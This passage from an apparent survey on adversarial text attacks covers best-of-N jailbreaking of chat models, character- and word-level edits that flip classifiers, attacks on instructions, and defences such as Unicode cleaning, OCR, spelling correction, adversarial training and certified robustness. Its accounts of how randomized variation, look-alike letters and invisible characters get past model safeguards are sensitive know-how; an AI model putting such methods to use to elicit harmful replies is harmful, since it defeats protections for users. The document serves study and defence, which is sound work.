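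The researchers then kept the variation but removed most of the randomness from the replies. The success rate on text fell by only 0.7% for Claude 3 Opus, but by 27.7% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The two tests show that varying the input matters more than resampling the reply, at least for most of these models. The success rate fell more for speech. They suspect that the services filter incoming sound heavily, which would remove some of the variation before it reaches the model.

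When Hughes and colleagues resubmitted successful inputs, the inputs worked again only about 20% of the time overall, with averages of 30% for text, 25% for images and 15% for speech. The researchers found no clear pattern in which variations worked for which requests, and models shown lists of successful and failed versions could not tell them apart. They conclude that the method exploits randomness in the system rather than finding reliably harmful patterns.

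That conclusion is a little too strong. If all variants of a request had the same 1% chance of success, one that worked once would work again 1% of the time. A recurrence rate of 15 to 30% suggests that varying the request finds versions that are much more effective than average, though rarely dependable.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, points out that if each variant gets one reply, the chance of breaking a request depends only on the average success rate over its variants, not on the spread among them. Spread can still help an attacker because a request that the model nearly always refuses has a success rate close to zero, which can't fall much further, so random changes tend to raise the average. Suppose a request never succeeds unedited, while one variant in 100 succeeds 30% of the time and the others never do. The average is 0.3%, and 500 tries have a 78% chance of breaking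 the request.

Variation could also make every version somewhat more likely to succeed by making the request unlike those in the model's safety training. This would raise the average too, so comparing varied with unvaried requests can't separate this effect from the effect of spread. The recurrence rates are evidence that spread is at least part of the cause.

### How success grows with the number of tries

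For most models and all three kinds of input, Hughes and colleagues could describe the results with a simple formula:

−log(success rate) = aN^(−b)

The logarithm is natural. The left side is zero when every request succeeds and grows as fewer do. The constant a sets the left side's starting level, and b sets how fast it shrinks as the number of tries, N, grows.

For Claude 3.5 Sonnet with text, the success rate was 41% after 100 tries and 78% after 10,000. The negative log of the success rate therefore fell from 0.892 to 0.248, a factor of 3.59, while N grew by a factor of 100. This gives b = log(3.59) / log(100), or about 0.28, and a is about 3.2.

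| Tries | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 41% | measured |
| 1,000 | 62% | formula |
| 10,000 | 78% | measured |
| 100,000 | 88% | formula |

Each tenfold increase in tries roughly halves the left side, so progress slows but doesn't stop. The last row extends the curve well beyond the data. Hughes and colleagues fitted the formula to the first 1,000 tries and predicted the final rates with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. The predictions were consistently too low for models with high final rates.

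### Why the curve has this shape

The slow growth seems surprising because the chance that N independent tries at a single request all fail is (1 − p)^N, where p is the success rate per try, and this falls exponentially as N grows. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explained it using the same data. The chance of repeated failure did fall exponentially for each request, but the requests differed enormously in difficulty. For example, if five requests have success rates per try of 10%, 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001%, on average 35% of them succeed within 100 tries, 55% within 1,000 and 75% within 10,000. Each tenfold increase in tries adds about one more successful request, and the hardest requests keep the average from rising faster.

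Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the formula with exponent b holds for large N exactly when the density of requests with a very small success rate p is proportional to p^(b−1). This also explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception. The attack succeeded on every request within the limit, so there was no tail of very hard requests, and the success rate rose faster than the formula allows.

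The same curve appears when models repeatedly attempt mathematics problems, with no attacker involved. Similar curves for text, images and speech therefore show that requests vary widely in difficulty in all three, but not that the model has the same weakness in each.

Other distributions of difficulty also fit, and lead to different forecasts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models the success rates with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Under this assumption, the share of requests that have not succeeded after N tries shrinks as a power of N. From 100 tries per request, the method predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline.

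Biroli instead models the logarithms of the success rates with a bell curve. Under that assumption, the exponent rises slowly with the number of tries, so a power law fitted to a small test would underestimate a large attack. Hughes and colleagues reported errors in that direction for their most vulnerable models. However, Biroli worked with open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, and in most experiments he added noise to the models' input vectors instead of editing characters. The competing formulas give similar predictions between 100 and 10,000 tries, so the choice between them matters mainly for attacks larger than anyone has tested.

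### Newer models

Hughes and colleagues (2025) report in the published version of their paper that the text attack also works on later reasoning models such as o1. A reply in the LessWrong discussion *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* gives a success rate of 69.2% for the smaller o1-mini after 3,000 tries, compared with nearly 90% for GPT-4o-mini. If these informal figures are right, reasoning reduced the attack's success only modestly.

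Feng and colleagues used random variation to attack GPT-4.1-mini, released in 2025. On a single try, random variation succeeded less often than an attack that uses specially generated text, but by 15 tries it succeeded more often. A safety test with only one try per question would have wrongly ranked random variation as the weaker attack.

A public competition gives a rough idea of how stronger models behave under many attempts. According to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 failed in only 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, yet it failed at least once on 13 of the 37 harmful behaviours tested. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in 8.5% of about 19,600 attempts, and at least once on all 37 behaviours. The competition doesn't replicate the earlier experiment, because people chose the attacks instead of generating random variations, and hid them in material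 that an AI agent was reading. Hughes and colleagues ran their image and speech tests on models from 2024 or earlier, and the rates on current models could be very different.

### Text read from an image

A picture of text lies between the two cases, because the model has to read words but receives pixels. Most invisible edits disappear when a program renders the text as an image. The edited and unedited versions produce the same picture, so the model can't treat them differently. Boucher bases a defence on this.

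Reading text from pixels also loses distinctions that the stored text preserves. A model that reads "paypaI" from a picture may mistake the capital I for a lowercase l, though a tokenizer would keep the two distinct, and it may overlook a decimal point only a few pixels wide. Typos and shuffled letters are still present in the image, and the attacker can also alter the pixels.

The image experiment by Hughes and colleagues bears on the tokenization argument because it changed only the appearance of the requests in the pictures, not their spelling. GPT-4o still gave harmful replies to 56% of them. Image models usually cut a picture into patches and turn each patch into a vector, but these vectors change gradually with the pixels, and there are no merges for an edit to block. This kind of failure therefore doesn't require misspelled words or unusual text tokens.

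Broken tokens may still make the attacks succeed more often. On the same model, images were consistently less effective than text, as would be expected if broken tokens contribute to the attacks' success. But small or faint lettering would also lower the success rate, because a model can't give a harmful answer to a request it can't read. Asking the models to transcribe each image would help separate these explanations.

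## Comparison with word substitution and paraphrase

A small edit can mislead a language model without breaking up any tokens. Replacing "great" with "superb" in a film review leaves every word correctly spelled and familiar to the model, yet such a replacement can turn a classifier's verdict from positive to negative. A word-level attack replaces whole words or tokens in this way, usually with near-synonyms. A meaning-level attack paraphrases, translates or reframes the text, or adds sentences to it. Here is one sentence attacked at each level:

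| Attack | "The film is great" becomes | Edit distance | What a reader notices | What a spelling corrector can fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| character-level | The film is grat | 1 | a typo | probably the whole edit |
| word-level | The film is superb | 5 | nothing, without the original | nothing |
| meaning-level | I enjoyed this film from start to finish | at least 23 | nothing, without the original | nothing |

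A limit of two or three character edits would rule out the synonym and the paraphrase, although both are harder to detect than the typo. Edit distance alone therefore can't show which kind of attack is the greater threat.

### How the attacks choose replacement words

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, which needs a model's scores but not its weights. It deletes each word in turn and measures how far the score for the correct label falls. If deleting a word changes the label, TextFooler adds the rise in the new label's score. It ignores common function words such as "the", then starts with the word that matters most:

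1. It finds up to 50 words with similar vectors (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7), using vectors designed for finding synonyms.
2. It keeps those that are the same part of speech as the original.
3. It puts each one into the sentence and discards it if an encoder gives the new sentence too low a similarity to the original.
4. If any remaining candidate changes the label, it uses the one with the highest similarity and stops. Otherwise it uses the one that lowers the correct label's score most and moves on to the next word.

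In one film review, TextFooler changed a classifier's answer by replacing "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully". As with typos, the effect depends mostly on which words the attack changes. On short film reviews, TextFooler lowered BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%, but only to 68.3% when it replaced the same share of words and picked them at random.

TextFooler takes its synonyms from a fixed list, regardless of context. It changed "One man shows the ransom money" to "One man testify the ransom money", because "testify" is close to a different sense of "show".

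Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, used a language model to find replacements that fit the context. Their program ranks words by masking each one instead of deleting it. It then runs the whole unmasked sentence through BERT once and takes the most likely words at each position as candidates. Nothing is masked in this step because, if "cat" were masked in "I like the cat", BERT could just as well predict "dog".

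Words with opposite meanings often fit the same context, so BERT-ATTACK uses a dictionary to remove antonyms for sentiment tasks. It still changed "highly recommend" to "inordinately recommend" in one review, which turned the model's answer from positive to negative.

TextGrad, which Hou, Jia and colleagues (2022) describe in *TextGrad*, needs the model's weights. It also takes its candidates from a language model, but it decides which tokens to replace and what to replace them with at the same time. Each position has a probability of being changed, and each candidate has a probability of being chosen. TextGrad then repeats three steps:

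1. It draws 20 edited texts at random according to these probabilities.
2. It computes the gradient of a loss for each text and averages the results.
3. It shifts the probabilities to lower the loss, keeping the expected number of changes within the limit.

One part of the loss is the original label's lead over the best other label, and it drops to zero once the label changes. The other part penalises words that are unlikely in their context. After the attack succeeds, further steps can therefore go towards making the text more fluent.

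### Success rate and edit distance

Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran these three methods and Charmer, their character-level search, on the same film-review sentences from SST-2. The similarity scores compare sentence embeddings.

| Method | Success on BERT | Edit distance | Similarity | Success on Llama 2-Chat 7B | Edit distance | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-ATTACK | 69.57% | 12.19 | 0.87 | 57.86% | 12.05 | 0.86 |
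| TextGrad | 94.04% | 21.61 | 0.75 | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| TextFooler | 95.16% | 17.17 | 0.82 | 85.79% | 20.91 | 0.79 |
| Charmer (fast version on Llama 2) | 100% | 1.47 | 0.90 | 95.47% | 2.55 | 0.83 |

Charmer succeeded more often than TextFooler on both BERT and Llama 2. TextFooler made about twelve times as many character edits as Charmer on BERT and eight times as many on Llama 2. On longer news items, Charmer's lead in success rate on BERT grew to about 20 percentage points, and TextFooler averaged 53.18 edits.

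Edit distance favours character-level attacks by design, since replacing one word with another may take five or more edits. TextFooler's 17 edits per sentence may amount to only about three words. But Charmer still has the advantage when the limit is on words. In their own tests on SST-2, Hou and colleagues set different limits on the share of a sentence that word-level attacks could change. At 5%, or one word in a sentence of 20, TextFooler succeeded 14.56% of the time and TextGrad 31.56%. Charmer succeeded on 64.02% of the sentences with a single character edit, which usually affects one word.

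The limit also changes how the word-level methods rank. When both could change up to 25% of the words, TextGrad succeeded 93.51% of the time and TextFooler 82.84%. Abad Rocamora and colleagues used each method's default settings instead, and TextFooler did slightly better. A difference of a few points between two attacks may therefore reflect their settings.

### Whether the meaning survives

Word-level attacks do worse still if only edits that preserve the meaning count as successes. Abad Rocamora and colleagues print the output of each method for the sentence "Everyone really likes the newest benefits", which comes from a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another:

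| Method | Edited sentence |
|---|---|
| TextFooler | Nobody really likes the newest benefits |
| BERT-ATTACK and TextGrad | Everyone really hates the newest benefits |
| Charmer | Everyone really Yikes the newest benefits |

All three word-level methods reversed the claim, so a model that changes its answer after such an edit may well be right. According to Abad Rocamora and colleagues, Hou and colleagues reported that 56.5% of TextGrad's attacks changed the meaning of the sentence. If the same share of its successful attacks on BERT did so, TextGrad's success rate there would fall from 94.04% to about 41% when counting only edits that preserve meaning.

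Tests with people also suggest that the damage depends on the task. Li, Ma and colleagues had three people label 100 original and 100 edited texts from each of two data sets. On film reviews, BERT-ATTACK's edits lowered the accuracy of their majority label from 91% to 85%. On MNLI, which uses pairs of sentences, accuracy fell from 90% to 70%. A review usually contains other clues to the reviewer's opinion, but a single word can decide whether one sentence follows from another. For example, if the first sentence says that a kid is running, it follows that a child is running, but not that a girl is.

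Jin and colleagues obtained more favourable results for TextFooler. On a scale from 0 (dissimilar) to 1 (similar), their judges gave edited film reviews an average similarity of 0.91 and sentence pairs 0.86. But Jin and colleagues asked the judges only whether the sentences were similar. When Morris and colleagues asked the stricter question of whether the edits preserved the meaning, two word-replacement attacks scored well below an acceptable rating.

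Character edits can change the meaning too. An older character-level search turned "likes" into "lies" by deleting one letter. Charmer changed "not able to be searched" to "Got able to be searched", which hides the negation that determines the answer. Charmer's similarity scores come from an encoder, so they don't show how often people would still understand the original sentence. The best human evidence that character edits preserve meaning comes from HotFlip, whose changes lowered readers' median accuracy at identifying news topics by less than two points. But news topics are an easy case, because many words in an item point to the same topic.

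### What readers notice

A reader who hasn't seen the original shouldn't be able to detect a good synonym, but attack programs often choose poor ones. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) showed 378 people more than 3,000 texts, including originals and versions edited by nine word-level attacks. Participants identified 60.3% of the edited texts as computer-altered and picked out the exact altered word in 52.38%.

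A typo is usually easier to see, but it raises less suspicion because people often make typos. "grat" looks more like an ordinary typo than some of Charmer's other edits, such as "for$ce" for "force". Of the edits discussed here, only look-alike letters and invisible characters leave a text looking unchanged even beside the original.

### Model calls and transfer

Synonym searches need fewer runs of the model than Charmer. TextFooler ran BERT an average of 166 times for each short film review, 357 times for each news item and 1,134 times for each long review. BERT-ATTACK needed 213 runs for each news item and 454 for each long review. Charmer needs nearly 2,000 runs for an average SST-2 sentence, and its fast version needs about 470.

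This difference is less visible in running times, because a graphics processor can test many candidates at once. Charmer took 1.27 seconds per SST-2 sentence and TextFooler took 0.90. The difference would matter much more to an attacker who pays for every call to a commercial model.

BERT-ATTACK can also be slow, even though it makes few calls to the target. In tests by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, it averaged 240 seconds per SST-2 sentence, and the time varied enormously between sentences. A likely cause is that it lists every combination of candidate tokens when a word consists of several tokens. A three-token word with 50 candidates per token has 125,000 combinations to score.

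An attacker can avoid calls to the target model by finding an edit on another model and reusing it, but many edits don't transfer. Jin and colleagues collected long film reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool BERT, and two older kinds of network still labelled 84 to 85% of them correctly. Transfer was much better on short sentence pairs, where two other models correctly labelled only 55 to 58% of the altered pairs that had fooled BERT. Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that edits from Charmer and TextFooler both succeeded considerably less often on models other than the one attacked, with no clear difference between the two methods.

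### Training against one kind of edit

A model can become more robust to typos without becoming more robust to synonyms. The evidence comes from adversarial training, in which an attack edits the training sentences and the model learns to treat each edited sentence like the original. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained BERT on SST-2 with edits from either Charmer or TextGrad, repeating each experiment from five random starting points. They then attacked the trained models with TextFooler and with Charmer limited to one edit.

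| Training | Accuracy without edits | Character-level success | Word-level success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 92.43% | 64.02% | 95.16% |
| with character edits | 87.20% | 20.34% | 95.17% |
| with word edits | 80.94% | 67.34% | 71.36% |

Training on character edits cut the success of character-level attacks by more than two thirds but had no effect on word-level attacks. Training on word edits reduced word-level success by about 24 points. Character-level success rose by 3.3 points, which Abad Rocamora and colleagues interpret as harm, but the standard deviation between training runs was 4.9 points, so the rise may be due to chance. It is safer to conclude only that training on word edits didn't help against character-level attacks. The success rates of the two attacks can't be compared directly, because only Charmer, the character-level attack, was limited to a single edit.

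The separation makes sense if the two kinds of training teach different skills. A model must connect unusual strings of tokens with familiar words to withstand typos, and respond the same way to different familiar words to withstand synonyms.

Training on word edits also reduced accuracy on unedited sentences more, by 11.5 points compared with 5.2. This may be because many of TextGrad's edits change the meaning. If training turns "likes" into "hates" but keeps the old label, the model learns to ignore a word that should have changed its answer.

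Even robustness to synonyms isn't a single property. Hou and colleagues trained BERT on the output of one word-level attack and tested it with others. These are the models' accuracies on SST-2:

| Training | No edits | TextFooler | BERT-ATTACK | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 93.14% | 15.98% | 12.63% | 6.04% |
| with TextFooler's edits | 88.16% | 49.70% | 20.81% | 16.03% |
| with TextGrad's edits | 80.40% | 33.94% | 27.62% | 50.58% |

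Each model did best against the attack used to train it. Training on TextFooler's edits raised accuracy against TextFooler by 34 points, but against the other two methods by only 8 to 10. Testing a defence only against the attack used to train it would therefore make it look much stronger than it is.

### Edits to instructions

In 2023, Zhu, Wang and colleagues, in *PromptRobust*, compared edits at four levels on models that follow instructions. They edited the instruction, such as a request to classify a review, and left the material it applied to unchanged. For each edited instruction they calculated

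performance drop = 1 − (score with the edited instruction / score with the original).

A drop of 0.33 means the model lost a third of its original performance. The figures below are averages over 13 data sets and six models, although two models did not produce usable results on some data sets.

| Level | Method | Average drop |
|---|---|---|
| characters | DeepWordBug | 17% |
| characters | TextBugger | 21% |
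| words | TextFooler | 31% |
| words | BERT-ATTACK | 33% |
| sentences | appending "and true is true" or a similar phrase | 11% |
| sentences | appending a random string of letters and digits | 12% |
| meaning | instructions written in six other languages, then translated into English | 22% |

Word replacements did the most harm on average, and the difference was greatest on mathematics, where they lowered performance by 42 to 49% and character edits by 14 to 18%. The results varied so much that most of the standard deviations are larger than the averages. (The paper's introduction gives the average drop for word-level attacks as 39%, which doesn't match its results.)

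The character-level methods in *PromptRobust* were DeepWordBug and TextBugger, both from 2018, which may explain why this order seems to contradict Charmer's lead over TextFooler. TextFooler also beat these two on SST-2 in tests by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, with both BERT and Llama 2, so a stronger character-level search could have changed the order in *PromptRobust* as well. The comparison shows that two early typo attacks did less harm than two synonym attacks, but it doesn't establish this for typos and synonyms in general.

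Replacing a word in an instruction may also change the task, and then a lower score is not necessarily the model's mistake. Zhu and colleagues checked for this with a human study, in which at least 85% of participants found the edited instructions acceptable. Excluding the unacceptable instructions did not change their conclusions.

The average drop across all seven methods was 69% for Vicuna-13B, 51% for Llama 2-Chat 13B, 18% for ChatGPT and 8% for GPT-4. The GPT-4 test was easier because it reused instructions edited to mislead ChatGPT. Adding three worked examples to an instruction reduced the average drop from about a third to 21%, perhaps because the examples still showed the model what to do.

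Word edits also transferred better to ChatGPT. Zhu and colleagues gave ChatGPT the edited instructions that had most reduced the performance of two smaller models, Flan-T5-large and UL2. Word-level edits lowered ChatGPT's performance by an average of 11 to 18%, and character-level edits by 0 to 4%. The effect was inconsistent, and some edited instructions worked better than the originals.

### Instruction-tuned and reasoning models

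Neither comparison shows which attacks do more harm to 2026 models. Charmer did better than TextFooler on Llama 2-Chat, a small instruction-tuned model from 2023. The newest model in *PromptRobust* is GPT-4, and the paper did not test prompts that ask a model to reason step by step. The more recent tests don't answer the question either, because *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* covered mostly small classifiers, and Zinjad and colleagues combined typos with paraphrases.

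Even so, synonyms and paraphrases are arguably the greater concern for strong models, because larger models have become much better at recovering damaged words. DeepSeek-Reasoner, for example, could still solve most mathematics problems after their words had been scrambled. A paraphrase has no damaged words to recover, so a model that changes its answer must have responded to the wording itself.

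Software that filters prompts before they reach the model can also remove many character edits. Zhu and colleagues note that grammar tools can detect typos, whereas resisting word substitutions and paraphrases depends on the model's understanding. A filter can't flag a substituted word like "superb" without also flagging much ordinary writing. Users often rephrase requests, so a model that is sensitive to wording will give inconsistent answers even without an attack.

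The counterargument is that better models should handle paraphrases better as well as typos, because their training text contains many ways of saying the same thing and far fewer misspellings of any particular word. Some of the apparent damage from synonyms may also disappear once researchers exclude edits that change the right answer. If an edit replaced "likes" with "hates", a stronger model would correctly change its answer, and a careless test would count that as a successful attack.

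Wording seems to be a bigger concern than ordinary typos, because models have improved at reading misspelled text and spelling correction can help with the rest. This isn't true of every character-level edit, however. Llama-3.1-70B lost most of its accuracy on prompts with invisible characters, and a paraphrase that kept the question's meaning would have to be very unusual to do as much damage.

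## Which defences work against which edits

Software can remove some character-level edits before a model reads the prompt. An invisible character inside an English word serves no purpose, so a program can delete it and restore the original text exactly. A misspelling is harder to undo because the program has to guess the intended word. No defence handles every kind of edit, and most defences damage some legitimate text.

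### Cleaning the text

Suppose a sender disguises "paypal" by replacing the first p with a bold mathematical p, replacing the first a with a Cyrillic a, and inserting a zero-width space (ZWSP) after the y. Three cleaning steps restore the plain word. The token counts again assume a byte-level tokenizer that has learned only "pay" and "pal".

| Step | Text | Bytes | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| as received | 𝐩аy[ZWSP]pal | 13 | 11 |
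| NFKC normalization | pаy[ZWSP]pal | 10 | 8 |
| delete invisible characters | pаypal, with the Cyrillic letter | 7 | 5 |
| map look-alikes | paypal | 6 | 2 |

NFKC replaces only the bold letter because it is the only compatibility variant in the string. It misses some decorative styles, such as small capitals ("ᴘᴀʏᴘᴀʟ"), which Unicode treats as separate letters. It can also change numbers, as when "1½ tablets" becomes "11⁄2 tablets".

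Deleting invisible characters also removes any message encoded in them, like those Graves tested. Boucher recommends removing a standard set of them before the model runs, because they generally affect formatting rather than meaning. That is true of English, but not of all text:

- In Persian, the same six letters spell "names" without a zero-width non-joiner and "a letter" with one after the fourth letter.
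- In Sinhala, an Indic script, the usual spelling of "Sri" in "Sri Lanka" contains a zero-width joiner.
- Zero-width joiners hold family emoji together, and without them the family becomes a row of separate people. The flags of England, Scotland and Wales are a black flag followed by invisible characters, so all three would turn into the same black flag.

A filter can avoid most of this damage by keeping joiners only between emoji or between letters of scripts that use them, but it would then miss some invisible edits to Persian text.

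Look-alikes are the hardest of these edits to clean up. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (Unicode Technical Standard 39) defines a "skeleton" for every string by replacing each character with a representative of its group of look-alikes. Two strings with the same skeleton are easy to confuse, so a mail filter could compare the skeleton of a web address with that of "paypal". But skeletons are only for comparison and shouldn't be given to a model as a prompt, because the standard's table maps 1 to l, 0 to O and m to rn, which turns "10 mg" into "lO rng".

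Converting every Cyrillic look-alike to a Latin letter would damage Russian text. The Russian word "сор", which means litter, would become "cop". Boucher observes that people often mix languages within a sentence but rarely mix alphabets within a word, and suggests finding each word's main script and converting only the letters from other scripts. This repairs "pаypal" written with a Cyrillic "а" and leaves "сор" unchanged. It misses "peace" spelled entirely in Cyrillic look-alikes, and also "paypaI" with a capital I, because neither word mixes scripts.

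A stricter filter could discard any word that mixes scripts, but it would need exceptions for words such as "Tシャツ", Japanese for "T-shirt". Boucher warns that discarding mixed words would create a new way to attack the model. If an attacker put a Cyrillic "о" in "not", the sentence "The shop is not open" would reach the model as "The shop is open".

*Text Processing Like Humans Do* tested a cruder rule on English text, replacing each unusual character with the ordinary letter or punctuation mark that looked most like it as an image. This almost completely undid the hand-made accents, though it slightly harmed performance on clean text by altering foreign words. It worked less well on the more varied replacements taken from Unicode names. For one abusive comment, a classifier's total score across six categories of toxicity was 3.29 before any edit. Adding accents lowered the score to 0.11,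 and the rule raised it to 3.57. The varied replacements lowered it to 0.82, and the rule raised it only to 1.69.

Direction controls need different treatment, because deleting them leaves the characters in the wrong order. If a file contains the digits 4321 and an override that displays them as 1234, a program can either apply Unicode's display rules and give the model 1234, or ignore the override when displaying the text so that the user also sees 4321. Boucher describes both options. The first needs care with Hebrew and Arabic, since copying their letters from the screen in left-to-right order would store every word backwards. He suggests applying backspaces before the model runs or displaying a warning, since few applications need them as input.

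### Reading the text from an image

Boucher's most general defence renders the text as an image, reads it back with optical character recognition (OCR), and gives the result to the model. The model then receives roughly what a person would see, and it doesn't need retraining.

The test used the edited sentences from the attack on Facebook's English-to-French translation model, 500 for each of the four classes of edit. A program resolved the control characters, drew each sentence in GNU Unifont, and read it with Tesseract, an OCR program tuned to that font. This stopped all attacks that used invisible characters, reorderings or deletions, and most of those that used look-alikes. It also lowered the translation score on unedited sentences by 6.2%, because Tesseract sometimes misread clean text. It misread look-alikes more often, so the protection weakened as their number increased.

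Much of this success probably didn't depend on rendering the text as an image. Resolving the control characters should be enough to undo reorderings and deletions, and a filter can delete invisible characters. That leaves look-alikes as the main reason to use OCR, but OCR handled them worst. The attacks were also designed against the translation model alone. An attacker who knew about the OCR step could look for characters it misreads.

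Boucher did not test the OCR defence on a chat model, whose prompts may contain code, tables or emoji that OCR reproduces poorly. OCR also leaves typos in the text.

### Spelling correctors and robust encodings

Typos in ordinary letters also pass through every cleaning step. In 2019, Pruthi and colleagues proposed putting a second model in front of the classifier to guess the intended word behind each misspelling. In 2020, Jones and colleagues introduced robust encodings, which don't require guessing. They group words that typos could turn into the same string and give the classifier a single symbol for the whole group. For example, "film" and "firm" can both become "fim" when a letter is missing, so an encoding might treat them as the same word. The typo then makes no difference, but the classifier can no longer tell the two words apart.

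Both groups tested their defences against attacks that obeyed five limits:

- no more than one edit per word
- no change to a word's first letter
- no change to its last letter
- no edits to words of fewer than four letters
- only lowercase English letters in the edits.

These limits are meant to keep every word recognisable. Abad Rocamora and colleagues object that a reader can still understand a sentence when one word is unrecognisable, so a real attacker has no reason to obey the limits. They put each defence in front of a BERT classifier for film reviews and attacked the defended classifier with Charmer, their character-level search.

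| Defence | Accuracy without edits | Attack success within the limits | Attack success without the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 92.43% | 96.65% | 100% |
| spelling corrector | 88.53% | 70.34% | 100% |
| robust encodings | 83.94% | 0.96% | 100% |

Robust encodings stopped nearly every attack within the limits, but lowered accuracy on clean text by 8.5 points. Without the limits, neither defence stopped any attacks. Charmer needed fewer edits on average to defeat the corrector (1.28) than the undefended classifier (1.47).

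The researchers then lifted one limit at a time and kept the other four:

| Limit lifted | Success against the corrector | Success against robust encodings |
|---|---|---|
| only lowercase English letters | 99.22% | 98.09% |
| first letter unchanged | 98.58% | 88.93% |
| last letter unchanged | 93.91% | 71.72% |
| one edit per word | 74.09% | 5.46% |
| no edits to short words | 74.61% | 0.96% |

Allowing characters other than lowercase letters weakened both defences the most. These characters include the space, which can split a word in two, so that a defence working word by word has to interpret "wonder" and "ful" separately. The spam filters that missed "fr ee" had the same problem. A cleaning step can remove unusual characters, but it can't remove spaces without also joining separate words.

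Some of Charmer's edits change the meaning of the sentence, so a 100% success rate probably overstates the number of real errors. Even so, the original tests greatly overstated the protection that correctors give. Abad Rocamora and colleagues consider adversarial training more promising because it also worked when Charmer ran without the five limits. A corrector may still be worthwhile for accidental typos, which aren't chosen to defeat it.

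### Asking the model to restore the text

A chat model can also clean up a prompt itself. Zhuo and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-30B, which solved 94.1% of the mathematics problems without noise. Telling the model to clean up the prompt or giving it one worked example helped, but much less as the noise increased.

| Invisible characters after each visible one | No instruction | Instruction | One example |
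|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.4% | 66.0% | 78.8% |
| 2 | 4.7% | 9.5% | 20.8% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 3.1% | 8.5% |

With one invisible character, the instruction raised the share of replies that contained an accurate copy of the problem from 22.4% to 82.2%.

A simple filter would do better in all three cases. Deleting the inserted characters restores the problem exactly, so the model should score the same 94.1% as on clean text. No filter can undo typos or shuffled letters, so a restoration prompt would be more valuable there, but it helped less. When 30% of the eligible words had typos, telling the model to rewrite the problem raised accuracy only from 48.2% to 48.7%. When half of them had typos, the same instruction lowered accuracy from 29.5% to 25.3%. Rewriting raised accuracy from 71.6% to 76.0% when 30% of the words had shuffled letters, but lowered it from 40.7% to 34.5% when all of them did.

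Drawing the model's attention to invisible characters may also backfire if they carry a message, as the effect of hints in Graves's tests suggests.

### Certified robustness

A defence that withstands one attack may fail against a stronger search, as the spelling corrector did. A certificate rules this out for up to k edits to a particular text by proving that the classifier is k-robust there, meaning that k or fewer edits cannot change its answer. A robust answer can still be wrong, so researchers usually report verified accuracy, the share of texts for which the classifier's answer is both correct and certified.

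Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, describe a method called LipsLev that computes certificates for small classifiers that read characters. It uses the classifier's margin m(S), the score of the predicted label minus the score of the runner-up, and a number G, the Lipschitz constant, that limits how much one edit can change the margin:

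|m(S) − m(S′)| ≤ G × d(S, S′)

Here d is the edit distance. If the margin is 2.6 and G is 1, two edits can reduce the margin to 0.6 at worst, so the label can't change. A third edit might make the margin negative. The certified distance is therefore m(S)/G rounded down, which is 2 in this case.

To find G, LipsLev calculates a limit on how much each layer can magnify a difference between two inputs, then multiplies these limits. For an ordinary classifier, the resulting G is far too large for certification. With normal training on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, G ranged from 129 to 2,850 depending on how the researchers measured vector size, and no sentence received a certificate. LipsLev therefore divides each layer's output by its limit during training, which keeps G at 1 or below. This made certificates possible but lowered accuracy from 86–89% to 63–67%. Always giving the same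 answer would have scored 55.7%.

The table compares verified accuracy with accuracy under attack by Charmer. For each data set, it shows the version of the classifier with the highest verified accuracy at two edits.

| Data set | Accuracy without edits | After Charmer, 1 edit | Verified, 1 edit | After Charmer, 2 edits | Verified, 2 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (news topics) | 74.80% | 62.20% | 38.80% | 46.47% | 13.93% |
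| SST-2 (film-review sentences) | 69.69% | 45.26% | 18.69% | 26.11% | 1.83% |
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 69.57% | 61.17% | 28.73% | 52.20% | 6.80% |
| Fake-News (articles) | 98.00% | 92.00% | 91.33% | 79.33% | 75.33% |

The true robustness lies between the two figures, because Charmer can miss a harmful edit and LipsLev can fail to certify a text that no edit would harm. For one edit, the researchers could find the exact figure by testing every neighbouring text, up to 85,686 of them for a single input. On AG-News, 62.07% of the items were correctly classified and robust. Charmer had therefore found nearly all the vulnerable items, while LipsLev had certified well under two thirds of the robust ones. LipsLev was much faster, taking about 0.01 seconds compared with 29 seconds for testing every neighbour. For two edits, the exhaustive test took too long to finish.

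Longer texts were easier to certify, probably because one character matters less in them. That may partly explain the much better results on Fake-News, though they come from only 50 articles.

LipsLev covers only small convolutional classifiers, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues give three reasons why it doesn't extend to large language models. First, one character edit can change several tokens, and nobody has a method for calculating a tokenizer's Lipschitz constant. Second, transformers, the networks behind these models, do poorly on some classification tasks when they read single characters. Third, transformers have no finite Lipschitz constant unless researchers modify them. A byte-reading model would avoid only the tokenizer problem. The July 2026 review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* still uses LipsLev as an example in its section on certifying language models.

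### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing can certify larger classifiers, including ones that read tokens, because it treats the classifier as a black box. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, build on a version that deletes tokens at random:

1. A program makes many copies of the text and deletes each token with a set probability, such as 90%.
2. The classifier labels every shortened copy.
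3. The most common label becomes the answer.

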